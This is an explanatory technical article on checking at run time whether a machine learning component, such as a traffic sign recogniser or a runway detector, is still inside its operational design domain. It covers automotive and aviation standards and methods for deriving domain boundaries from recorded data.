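# Checking whether a deployed machine learning component is still in the context it was built for

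## Why the context needs watching as well as the outputs

Context monitoring means checking, while a machine learning component is in use, whether it is still in the conditions its developers built and tested it for. The evidence that such a component is safe comes largely from tests, which cover only some conditions. When conditions change, that evidence can stop applying while the component keeps producing the same kind of output.

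*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a stop sign recogniser, which takes an image from a car's camera and decides whether it contains a stop sign. Suppose engineers test it on a large sample of images from public streets in Germany and find that it misses very few signs. The car might then cross into France, or the German authorities might redesign the sign. Over the years, new buildings and new kinds of road user also change the scenes in which the signs stand. In all these cases the recogniser still returns "stop sign" or "no stop sign", and nothing in its answer shows that the context has changed. The dangerous failure is a confident "no stop sign" at a junction that has one, which is hard to spot from the outputs alone because the same answer is correct for nearly every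 other stretch of road.

Traffic signs change often and differ between countries. Germany introduced, changed or dropped more than 40 signs in 2017 alone, according to Kläs (2018) in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, a white paper for the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE. *TSCLIP* (2024) compares sign images from ten regions and finds different patterns even for common signs such as "stop" and "no parking". *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that some visual differences remain between countries that have signed the same convention on road signs.

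Some traffic sign recognisers lose more accuracy than others when used in a new country. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, cite earlier findings that models trained on one region's signs often do markedly worse in another, even on categories with the same name. In their own tests, which kept the target region out of the training data, the result varied with the type of model. So the German recogniser may work perfectly well in France, but nobody has measured its accuracy there, and the German test results are not enough to establish it.

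### The basic terms

The recogniser is a *data-driven component*, meaning that its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its *application context* is the conditions in which it is operating now, including place, weather, users, equipment and time. Its *valid context* is the conditions for which its developers built it and have evidence of its performance. Engineers call the written specification of the valid context the *operational design domain*, or ODD. The Fraunhofer researchers call it the "target application scope".

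In the stop sign example, the ODD is "public streets in Germany". Kläs had earlier offered a stricter version, in which the scope is a statistical population with limits in time, place and subject matter. His example is the set of all valid traffic signs in Germany as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. Without the date, a redesigned sign on a German street would still count as inside the scope, even though no test image showed it.

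A *context monitor* checks at run time whether the current application context lies inside the valid context. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a very simple one for traffic sign recognition, which compares the vehicle's GPS coordinates with the boundaries of the application scope. The recogniser uses only the image, so the coordinates add independent information, and the monitor can raise an alarm at the border, before the first foreign sign is in view.

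### Three sources of uncertainty

A classification that Kläs and A. M. Vollmer proposed in 2018 helps explain why good test results leave this gap. They divide the uncertainty in a component's answers into three layers, which they draw as the shells of an onion.

The innermost layer is model fit. A learned model only approximates the true relation between images and signs, so it makes some errors even on sharp, well-lit images of the kind it was built for. The next layer is data quality. Poor light, low resolution or an out-of-focus lens causes errors beyond those the model would make anyway. The outer layer is scope compliance, which is whether the model is operating within its intended scope.

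Testing deals with the innermost layer. The engineers draw a representative sample from the valid context, count the failures and compute an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. This rate is a conditional probability, the chance of failure *given that* the component is inside its valid context.

This figure averages over the quality of the inputs in the test set. If the engineers removed dark and blurred pictures, the figure applies only to good pictures. If they kept a realistic share of bad ones, it applies to the mixture, and the risk on a wet evening with a dirty lens may be far higher. The model also can't be relied on to warn of poor input. Kläs points out that knowing an image is low resolution doesn't help identify the object in it, though it is a good reason to doubt the answer. Many training methods therefore discard that information, so anyone who wants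 to use it to estimate uncertainty has to measure it separately.

Testing cannot measure the outer layer. More German test images give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in Germany but no information about France. There are infinitely many possible inputs outside the scope and no way to sample them representatively, so Kläs and colleagues assume in their stop sign calculation that every use outside the scope ends in failure. A component can also leave its scope just because time passes. All test data come from the past, and in most practical settings the relation between inputs and correct answers eventually changes. This is called concept drift, and Kläs considers it unavoidable in the long run unless the relation rests solely on stable physical laws.

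If the engineers gathered all their images between May and October, they have probably never tested the recogniser on a sign half covered by snow. A car in Bavaria in January is then within the written specification, even though the model was not trained or tested on any winter images.

### Specified conditions, training data and model scope

Much confusion about monitoring comes from treating different sets of inputs as the same. The snow-covered sign, for example, belongs to one set but not to another. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three such sets.

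The first is the set of inputs that comply with the ODD. The second is the training distribution: all inputs of the kind from which the training data came. An input unlike these is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. The third is the *model scope*, the set of inputs on which a particular trained model is correct. This last notion comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, who write it as

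D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where f(x) is the model's answer to the input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. The model scope belongs to one model. A second network, trained on the same data with a different design, will have a different one.

Dario and colleagues apply the scheme to a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft and draws a box around it. Their ODD requires clear daylight without fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and exactly one runway for which the aircraft is in the right position to land. The right position is a cone of approach in which, among other limits, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, descending at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with no more than 10 degrees of roll to either side. The images in the following table, one for each region of the diagram, are invented to fit those limits.

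| Runway image | Inside the ODD? | Like the training images? | Is the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles out, descending at 3 degrees, wings level, clear day, sharp picture; the box fits the runway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same approach with the camera slightly out of focus; the box still fits | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same approach with heavy sensor noise; the model finds no runway | Yes | No | No |
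| 1.5 nautical miles out at another airport, clear day, sharp picture of ordinary brightness; the box covers only half the runway | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 nautical miles out, clear day | No | Either | Either, but the system should not rely on it |

In the fourth image, the position, weather and picture are all in order, but the model still fails because Dario and colleagues accept a predicted box only if the area it shares with the true box is at least 0.7 of the area the two cover together. In their main experiment, the model got about 13 per cent of the test images wrong even though those images passed both a check of the landing cone and a check of simple image statistics. The checks were crude, so some of these images may have been unusual in ways that nobody measured. Unfamiliar input cannot explain a result from Guérin and colleagues, who used an image classifier that misclassified 127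 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on.

Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution wholly inside the ODD. They acknowledge that this is a choice, which reflects the view that developers ought to collect data to represent conditions already specified. Real datasets can include data from outside the ODD. When they checked the 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD, a public collection of landing pictures, only 7,868 (about 64 per cent) were inside the landing cone, and they removed the rest before training. They also draw the model scope inside the ODD. A model may well be right at 5 nautical miles, but they leave such cases out because the system should never use it there.

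The edges of the three sets also differ in kind. Engineers can write the limit of 3 nautical miles into a rule, but the training distribution has no such edge. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from about 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38, with no obvious step at which the pictures became "out of distribution". The model scope has a sharp edge, but nobody can find it during operation because that requires the true answer for every input, and the system uses the model because it lacks those answers.

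The region an image lies in also doesn't determine which monitor can catch it. In the runway study, the ODD explicitly excludes fog. But the ODD monitor received only the aircraft's position and attitude, so a foggy image taken from the right place passed it. The researchers therefore used fog to test the monitor of image statistics instead.

### What each kind of check can catch

An output check examines the component's answers, or the internal values it computes along the way. It is the only check that could detect the problem in the fourth image in the table, because the context there is valid and a context monitor correctly gives no alarm. The box may have implausible proportions, or vanish for one frame and return in the next. The confidence score may be low, or several separately trained models may disagree.

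Better detection of unfamiliar inputs would not remove the need for output checks. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. In 18 experiments where the unfamiliar images showed classes of object unknown to the classifier, the detector stopped a median of less than 93 per cent of the classifier's errors. It stopped a smaller share when the images were altered or deliberately attacked. The remaining errors were on familiar images, which the detector had correctly accepted.

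The car in France is the opposite case. A recogniser that misses a foreign sign can confidently return "no stop sign" frame after frame, leaving an output check with nothing to detect. The GPS position immediately shows that the car is outside the context the recogniser was built for. A context check also runs before the model does, and it consists of rules about measured quantities, which engineers can verify and certify in the ordinary way. An output check relies on values from the network whose competence is in doubt. Dario and colleagues found their output check much less useful on corrupted images than on normal ones, and they attributed this to its dependence on the network. The weakness of the context check is that it raises the alarm in France even if the recogniser gets every French sign right.

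Some failures can pass both ODD checks and output checks. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, describe a landing model that marks the four corners of the runway. Its last step computes each corner as a weighted average of positions in the image, so it returns four plausible points whether or not a runway is there. An image can therefore satisfy the ODD and yield confident, consistent outputs even though the network has detected none of the runway's features. They propose checking the network's internal activations for patterns such as runway edges and threshold markings. This check separated images with a runway from images without one very well, but that is easier than finding errors on images where the runway is in plain view. They call an image that fails the check "out-of-model-scope", whereas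 Guérin and colleagues and Dario and colleagues reserve that phrase for inputs on which the model is wrong, so an image can be out of scope under one definition but not the other.

The redesigned German sign is an even harder case for a simple monitor. The car is in Germany, so the GPS check passes, and the recogniser may miss the new sign without reporting any uncertainty. A monitor would raise an alarm only if its definition of the valid context included the date or the current catalogue of signs.

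Engineers therefore begin by writing down the conditions that make up the valid context, using recorded data where they cannot state a limit in advance. During operation, the system measures those conditions and compares incoming data with the training data. When the two differ, the engineers must judge whether the difference matters for performance. They must also include the chance of use outside the valid context in their risk estimate. They have to test the monitor, set its alarm level and decide on a *fallback*, which is what the system does when it may no longer rely on the component. After that, they must keep the definition of the valid context current.

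## Writing down what counts as a valid context

The specification of a valid context lists conditions and their limits, such as "rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour" or "within 3 nautical miles of the runway". During development, engineers use it to decide which data to collect and which tests to run. During operation, the context monitor compares current conditions with it. The car and aviation industries both call this document the operational design domain (ODD), but they define the term slightly differently.

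### The automotive and aviation definitions

The car industry's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

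The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept much of this wording but applied it to something smaller. In the version that Dario and colleagues quote, the ODD belongs to "a given AI/ML constituent", which is EASA's name for a data-driven component together with the processing steps around the model. EASA uses a separate term, the *operational domain* (OD), for the conditions of the whole system, because a system-level description lacks the detail engineers need to select training data. For example, a landing system might work by day and night because it has radio guidance as well as a camera, while the ODD of its runway detector covers only daylight.

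A car maker's operational design domain (ODD) corresponds to EASA's operational domain (OD), as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The automotive standards also use the term "operational domain", but for any set of operating conditions, whether or not a particular system is meant to work in them.

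The main automotive document on how to write an operational design domain (ODD) is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization. The first edition, from August 2023, is current. The British standards body, BSI, turned its earlier list of conditions into a companion guide, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025). The industry association ASAM (2025) supplies a file format, OpenODD, whose version 1.0.0 dates from April 2025.

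Aviation has no settled rule yet. EASA set out its two terms in a Concept Paper, which it describes as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The current version, Issue 02, covers machine learning, including deep learning, and leaves large language models to later issues. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI, and it planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

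### From a list of conditions to a specification

Engineers start by listing the variables that could affect the component. ISO sorts them into three groups:

- scenery, which covers everything fixed in place, such as roads, junctions and signs;
- environmental conditions, which include weather, light, dust and even radio connectivity;
- dynamic elements, which are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

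Werner and colleagues use the same groups for aircraft and add one for learned components, which covers quantities that other parts of the system pass to the component. They take the first entries from a *concept of operations*, a plain description of who will use the system, for what, and in which scenarios. They then go through existing standards and ask experts what is missing. This procedure assumes that somebody can describe the use in advance, which is harder for a general-purpose model whose users choose the task.

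The resulting hierarchy is a *taxonomy*, in which rainfall is a kind of weather and weather is an environmental condition. Each variable needs a range. ISO requires the specification's writer to give an objective measurement for every variable, and gives the example of light rain as less than 2.5 mm per hour. A range can also involve time, such as heavy rain lasting no more than two minutes. If engineers can't state a limit in advance, they may be able to compute one from recorded data.

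The level of detail matters because, under the ISO standard, including a broad category also includes everything the standard lists beneath it. A manufacturer who writes only "rainfall: included" has therefore claimed that the vehicle can drive in a cloudburst. Including a zone on the map likewise includes everything inside it, unless the text explicitly excludes something.

A taxonomy can't express how the variables constrain one another, so engineers need an *ontology*, which adds relations between the entries. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. 60 km/h and light rain are each acceptable separately, but the combination is outside the ODD. A specification with only separate ranges would have to allow 60 km/h in the rain or forbid it in the dry.

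The last step is to link each variable in the component's ODD to its counterpart in the system's OD, where one exists, as EASA asks applicants to do. Engineers must also link each variable to data, to show that the training and test sets cover the stated conditions. Werner and colleagues propose a table for this, with columns for the variable, its value and unit, and whether it is included or excluded. For learned components, they add the sensor that supplies the value and the expected statistical distribution. The distribution matters because a test result carries over to operation only if the test data and operational data have the same distribution. If 2 per cent of the test images show rain but a car drives in rain a third of the time, the average error rate from the test may be wrong for that car, even though every image is within the limits.

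The following table sketches such a specification for the German stop sign recogniser. The entries are invented, except for the rain and speed limits, which come from ISO's examples.

| Group | Condition | Rule | Value | Source during operation | Source for the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Country | Include | Germany | GPS and map | GPS position stored with each image |
| Scenery | Sign design | Include | Official catalogue of the collection year | Date and current catalogue | Date stored with each image |
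| Environment | Rainfall | Include | Below 2.5 mm/h | Rain sensor or weather service | Weather records for that time and place |
| Environment | Snow on the sign | Exclude | Any amount | No separate sensor | Labels added by hand |
| Dynamic elements | Speed of the car | Include | Up to 70 km/h dry, 40 km/h in rain | Wheel sensors | Speed stored with each image |
| Operating parameters | Camera resolution | Include | As in the training images | Camera status | Image file |

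OpenODD lets engineers store such rules in machine-readable formats, including spreadsheets and structured text files, and convert between them. It covers both the ODD and the *current operational domain*, the conditions around the vehicle at this moment. A program can then compare the two directly if it has the current values.

ISO also defines a *target operational domain*, the real conditions of the place where an operator wants to use the vehicle. A city might want a shuttle on a route where it snows every winter, while the shuttle's ODD excludes snow. ISO allows the operator to go ahead only with measures that deal with the difference, such as a fallback manoeuvre when snow begins. ISO expects some difference between the target operational domain and the ODD in every practical case.

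### Position and weather, or brightness and visible objects

Every variable so far describes the world or the vehicle. Engineers can also specify a valid context by the properties of the input itself. For a camera, these might be brightness, contrast, blur and the objects that must appear in the picture.

System-level conditions are easier for pilots, drivers and regulators to understand, and sensors other than the camera can often check them. But they may miss things that affect the model. Two pictures taken from the same position in the same weather can differ greatly if one camera has a dirty lens. Image properties are closer to what affects the model, but they don't identify the cause. A dark picture may mean dusk, a tunnel or a fault in the exposure control. Image brightness may also stay normal when a car crosses into France, even if the model wasn't built for French roads.

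The two levels can also be combined. Dario and colleagues describe an approach by Cappi and colleagues that translates the conditions of a landing system into requirements on its images. It uses the aircraft's position and the camera's geometry to calculate where the runway should appear in the image, so the image requirement can be traced to the system's OD.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give a broader account for aviation in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They pass the OD down through the layers of a system, as engineers already do with requirements, so that the component and the model inside it each have their own ODD. The variables include weather, image properties, the state of the aircraft and the health of its equipment. The equipment health variables record whether the component must still work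 when, for example, a sensor has failed.

One example is a component used during take-off, with only two variables. Speed may range from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound), and altitude from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The model's own operational design domain (ODD) starts at 0 feet because there is too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model. The component must still handle an airport below sea level, but without sending those inputs to the model.

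Kaakai and colleagues then ask what kinds of data such a component could meet, and several of their categories correspond to mistakes in the specification:

- **A limit in the wrong place.** Heavy cargo aircraft may exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and the upper limit should be 0.5. A range check would at least flag these flights.
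- **A missing variable.** The speed of sound rises with air temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. Suppose all the training data came from cooler air. On a hot day the model receives a Mach number that is within its range but stands for a higher airspeed than it did in training, and it responds as though the aircraft were flying more slowly. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty". They use a drop from 0.3 to 0.225 as an illustration, which is much larger than any real difference in temperature would cause.
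- **A processing error.** A mistake in scaling turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. The false value lies well inside the ODD and looks like any other.

Data that differs in a variable missing from the ODD is especially hard for a context monitor to detect. Kaakai and colleagues argue that if engineers could detect such data in operation, they would already have included the variable in the ODD. The redesigned German stop sign is an example, with the date as the missing variable. An output check may catch the consequence if the model's answer is outside a plausible range. For processing errors, Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the value with one from an independent source.

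### The runway detector's specification

Dario and colleagues wrote the ODD for the runway detector from the first section at system level, in four clauses. These require distinctive runway markings (such as threshold stripes and a centre line), exactly one runway for which the aircraft is inside the landing cone, a fully visible runway, and clear daylight without adverse weather.

Six ranges define the cone:

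| Variable | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 nautical miles | 3 nautical miles |
| Angle of descent towards the runway | 2.2° | 3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the approach line | 4° left | 4° right |
| Roll (wings tilting) | −10° | 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° | 0° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° | 10° |

These ranges are precise, and instruments on the aircraft can supply all six values. The surrounding clauses are less precise. In the original text, the lists of markings and adverse weather both end in dots, so the reader has to decide whether haze or a low sun counts as adverse weather.

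The second clause is a kind of relation that a taxonomy cannot express. An aircraft might be lined up with one of two parallel runways 300 metres apart. At 3 nautical miles, the other runway's approach line is only about 3 degrees to the side, so the aircraft is within the sideways limit for both runways. If it also meets the other limits for both, the clause is false. The angle grows as the aircraft approaches and passes the 4-degree limit at about 2.3 nautical miles, after which the clause is true. The aircraft can therefore enter the ODD partway through a normal landing, even if the weather and picture quality do not change. Checking this clause requires a map of the runways as well as the six values.

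The 64 per cent figure in the first section, 7,868 of 12,212 training images, comes from checking the cone alone. The image metadata gives the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and an estimated time of day. It has no information on weather or lighting, because the tool that generated the synthetic images does not provide any. The share of images that satisfy all four clauses is therefore at most 64 per cent.

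Dario and colleagues removed the other 4,344 images, but not everyone would have. Kaakai and colleagues and Werner and colleagues both allow a model's ODD to be wider than the system's OD, which can make the model more robust near the edge. Under that approach, an image from 3.2 nautical miles might be useful for training even if the system never relies on the model at that distance.

After the removal, the researchers split the remaining images by runway, because pictures of the same runway are too alike for a fair test. This left 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 others for validation. The first clause of the ODD, however, admits every runway with distinctive markings. The ODD limits the aircraft's roll in degrees but sets no numerical limit on the runway's appearance.

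### Why specifications stay incomplete

The vague first clause reflects a basic difficulty, which is that engineers often choose machine learning because they can't write a full specification. If they could state in rules what a runway looks like from every angle, they might not need a learned detector. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can still set conditions on position, speed or weather at system level. An ODD can therefore describe the circumstances of the task without defining the task itself, but in perception the two tend to overlap. For example, "distinctive markings" describes both a condition of use and part of what the model has to recognise.

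The number of combinations is a problem even when every variable is known. If the engineers divide each of the six ranges of the landing cone into five equal parts, they get 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and with only 6,410 training images, more than half of those combinations have no image. Adding four levels of light and three of haze raises the number to 187,500. In the table format of Werner and colleagues, each included condition is allowed in combination with every other included condition. An engineer who adds one line for rain and another for darkness therefore claims that the component works on a rainy night, whether or not anyone collected such images.

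Removing combinations that can't occur helps a little, but somebody has to know which ones they are and write them down. In the take-off example, Kaakai and colleagues exclude Mach 0 at 15,000 feet because the aircraft would have to be standing on a runway at that altitude, and no such runway exists.

Leaving out a variable means assuming that it doesn't matter. Werner and colleagues make this explicit and ask developers to validate the assumption for every variable they leave out. This is good advice, but it only works for omissions that someone has noticed. Kaakai and colleagues expect the rest to emerge during testing, ODD reviews or service, after which the engineers must add a variable or move a limit.

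Vague words are easier to fix. "Heavy rain" can become a number of millimetres per hour, and ISO insists on objective measurement to force that change. Yet its standard lists "clear" and "blurred" as kinds of lane marking, and leaves users to define the quality of road signs. The definitions have similar gaps. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) objects that terms such as "vehicle state" are unclear, and tries to replace them with formal logic.

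A precise condition may still be impossible to measure during operation. The table for the stop sign recogniser excludes signs covered by snow, but the car has no separate sensor to detect them. The sources disagree on whether such a condition belongs in an ODD. ISO requires each variable to be defined so that the vehicle can tell whether it is still within the limits. Werner and colleagues accept variables that a system can only infer, such as the weather in an image, because developers must still collect data for them. Their approach is better for choosing training data, but it allows a system to pass the run-time check when a written condition does not hold.

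### What practitioners reported

Much of this matches what engineers said in interviews for *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022). The researchers interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving, for about an hour each. Seven worked for two suppliers of vehicle systems, four for three car makers, and the other two for a research company and the Swedish transport authority. Four of the interviewees later met as a focus group, and the paper reports only the challenges and proposals that a majority of that group agreed with.

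None of the interviewees was entirely sure what a "context definition" should contain. Two thought it was the same as the ODD. Most of the others saw the context as the wider situation and the ODD as a representation of it, covering the part for which a manufacturer could promise safety. All of them accepted the SAE definition, but most thought it was incomplete and wanted it to include the condition of the vehicle's own sensors and the behaviour of the driver, who might be drunk or distracted. Ten wanted it to mention road and lane conditions explicitly.

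The interviewees also disagreed about where to begin. One started from the use case, explored the situations where it would arise, and derived the ODD from those. Another started with a provisional ODD, kept only the use cases that fitted it, and widened both as the team learned what the system could do. Heyn and colleagues suggest that the order is unclear because a learned component's behaviour depends on the data that define its context, so neither can be settled first.

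Several complaints were about how people passed on information. Engineers made assumptions about the context without recording them as assumptions, and colleagues later took them for facts. The developers who wrote the functions often had no part in defining the context, although they knew most about the technology's limits. Suppliers and car makers each used their own format, so a phrase such as "good weather conditions" could mean different things to a supplier and a car maker working under the same contract.

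The study is small, covers one industry and predates both ISO 34503 and OpenODD. Those documents address some of the complaints by providing a shared vocabulary and format. ISO 34503 also lists road surfaces and lane markings in detail and has an annex on conditions inside the vehicle. But neither document provides the test of completeness that one interviewee asked for. ISO 34503 states that an ODD will not cover everything a vehicle may meet in its target domain, and Werner and colleagues rely on expert review.

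The interviewees also said that when developers don't know the right context, they start with an ODD that is too strict and extend it in small steps, proving safety each time. This lengthens development and testing, and the finished system may not operate in conditions it could have handled.

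## Deriving the boundary from recorded data

Engineers who cannot write down the limits of a valid context may still have records of the system working in it. For example, they may know that speed and altitude both matter, but not which combinations occur in normal flight. They can compute a boundary around the recorded conditions and treat anything beyond it as outside the valid context. How well this works depends mostly on the shape of the boundary.

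Experts sometimes know a tendency but no limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example that summer is warmer than winter, which does not rule out any particular temperature in July. In its method, experts say how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. This helps testers choose representative cases, but the probabilities still depend on what the experts know.

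### Ranges and convex hulls

The simplest boundary uses the lowest and highest recorded value of each variable. This gives a rectangle for two variables and a box for more. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) uses a box for a component that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight. The component reads 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, and its ODD gives each one a lower and an upper limit. The designers may make these limits narrower than the sensors' full ranges where there are few records or the model performs badly. The component marks its estimate as invalid when a parameter is outside its limits.

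Like a written specification with only separate ranges, a box allows every combination of permitted values, including combinations that were never recorded. Suppose a chart shows encounters between two aircraft whose pilots always moved apart in good time, with a dot for each recorded state. The horizontal axis is the time until the aircraft are closest, from 0 seconds at the left to 40 at the right. The vertical axis is the height of the other aircraft relative to one's own, from 3,000 feet below to 3,000 feet above. At 40 seconds, all the dots are within 1,000 feet of one's own height. At 0 seconds, they are all between 1,000 and 3,000 feet above or below it. The dots form a V on its side, open at the left.

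The box around these dots covers the whole chart. It includes the two right-hand corners, where the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart with 40 seconds to go, although no dots are near those corners. It also includes the gap between the arms of the V, where the aircraft collide.

A *convex hull* is a tighter boundary, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every dot, like a rubber band stretched around pins. The hull here is a trapezium. It leaves out most of the area near the two right-hand corners but still includes the gap, because a convex shape that contains two points must also contain the straight line between them. In one recorded encounter, the other aircraft passed 2,000 feet above, and in another it passed 2,000 feet below. The point halfway between these two safe encounters is a collision, and it lies inside the hull.

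Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, note that a convex hull misses holes in the data, gaps between separate clusters, and edges that curve inwards. They conclude that being inside the hull seems necessary for a model to be valid, but not sufficient.

The empty areas can cause errors. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) describes an optimiser that searched for the best engine design according to a learned model. An early version had no hull around the training data, and it chose an engine with negative emissions. With a box instead, the optimiser again moved to an area without training data. A hull kept the designs close to the data, although it could exclude a better design farther away. An optimiser searches for such gaps, so this is a harsher test than ordinary traffic, but a car or aircraft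 can also enter one by chance.

With many variables, a convex hull has the opposite fault and excludes almost everything. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) randomly selected some of the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes for each picture, then checked what percentage of test pictures were inside the hull of a million training pictures. The result was 90 per cent with 10 numbers, 26 per cent with 20 and 1 per cent with 30. The test pictures were ordinary members of the same collection, so a monitor based on the 30-number hull would have rejected 99 per cent of familiar inputs.

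More data hardly helps, because the number of points needed for the hull to contain most new points grows exponentially with the number of variables. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that puts this number at about 2^(d/2)/d, or roughly 11 trillion for 100 variables. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) also finds exponential growth for three families of distributions. A hull is therefore usable for a handful of operating conditions, but not for images or the internal values of a network.

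Categorical variables cause a further problem. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) points out that the hull of a nurse, a farmer and a programmer contains mixtures of the three occupations that match no real person.

### Boundaries that follow the data

*One-class methods* learn a boundary from examples of normal data alone. A common one, the one-class support vector machine, scores each new point by its similarity to selected training points and accepts the point if the score is high enough. Unlike a hull, the resulting boundary can curve inward and exclude holes within the data. The engineer sets a parameter, ν, which caps the share of training points that the method may treat as outliers. A second parameter controls how closely the boundary follows the data, and Schweidtmann and colleagues describe choosing it automatically as challenging.

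The engineers first check the data for holes and gaps. They draw a circle around every data point and grow all the circles together. As the circles overlap, separate clusters merge, and rings of points close around holes, which later fill in. A hole or gap that lasts while the circles grow a great deal is probably a real feature of the data. If the engineers find one, they train a one-class support vector machine. Otherwise, they use the hull.

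*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method meant for certification. It places a simple function, called a *kernel*, around each recorded point and builds the boundary from these functions. The same records always give the same boundary, whatever order engineers load them in, and an assessor can trace the boundary back to particular records. The researchers avoid neural networks because a learned detector would need its own training, safety argument and ODD.

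### How the kernel method works

The engineers first set some records aside for later calibration. They remove duplicates from the rest, because an hour of steady cruising would otherwise produce thousands of identical points and distort the boundary. They also rescale the variables so that feet and seconds are comparable.

Each remaining record becomes an *anchor point* with an *affinity*, a number that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state x and anchor number i, it is

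α_i(x) = exp( −½ Σ_k (x_k − x_ik)² / v_ik )

where k runs over the variables and v_ik is the squared width of the kernel along variable k. The method combines the affinities of all N anchors into one value:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The result is close to 1 if one anchor is very near or if many are moderately near. The new state counts as inside the ODD if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

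An example with three anchors from the aircraft chart shows the calculation. Let one unit be 10 seconds or 1,000 feet, and let every squared width be 1. Anchor A is at 0 seconds with the other aircraft 2,000 feet above, B is at 0 seconds with it 2,000 feet below, and C is at 40 seconds with both at the same height. The new state is the collision, at 0 seconds and the same height. It is 2 units from A, 2 from B and 4 from C, so the three affinities are

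- A: exp(−2²/2) = 0.135
- B: exp(−2²/2) = 0.135
- C: exp(−4²/2) = 0.0003

and the combined value is 1 − 0.865 × 0.865 × 0.9997 = 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the collision is outside, although it lies on the edge of the convex hull of the three points.

If engineers have examples of conditions that must stay outside the boundary, they can add them as known bad points. They choose a maximum affinity for these points, ξ, which must be lower than ζ. The algorithm finds the bad point with the highest combined affinity, picks the anchor that contributes most to it, and multiplies that anchor's squared widths by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. It repeats this until every bad point has a combined affinity of at most ξ. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops.

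Suppose the collision is a known bad point, the maximum is 0.1 and the factor is one half. A and B contribute equally, so the algorithm takes A first. Halving its squared width reduces its affinity at the collision from 0.135 to 0.018 and the combined value from 0.25 to 0.15, which is still too high. The algorithm then halves the squared width of B, and the combined value falls to 0.04. The change also affects nearby states:

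| New state, at 0 seconds | Affinity before | Affinity after |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft 1,500 feet above | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Other aircraft 1,000 feet above | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Same height (collision) | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The state with 1,000 feet of separation was inside the boundary and is now outside, even though nobody marked it as bad. In 72 trials on artificial regions, Christensen and colleagues found that this kind of correction pushed out at most 5 per cent of the good points that had been inside.

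In the real method, the widths come from the spacing of the records. The algorithm measures the distance from each anchor to its nearest neighbour and takes the median. An anchor in a dense area gets a width of up to √(ln N) times the median, or about 3.7 times for N = 622,110 anchors, which is wide enough to bridge the gaps between neighbours. The width shrinks quickly as an anchor's nearest neighbour gets farther away, so an isolated record extends the boundary very little.

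### Setting the threshold

The engineers set the threshold, ζ, using the records held out at the start. They choose a *false-exclusion budget*, ε, the share of normal conditions they are willing to have wrongly excluded. They then compute the affinity of every held-out record and sort the values from lowest to highest. With n held-out records, ζ is the value at position ε(n + 1), rounded down. For 999 records and a budget of 10 per cent, ζ is the 100th lowest value. A budget of 1 per cent needs at least 99 records, because with fewer the position would be zero.

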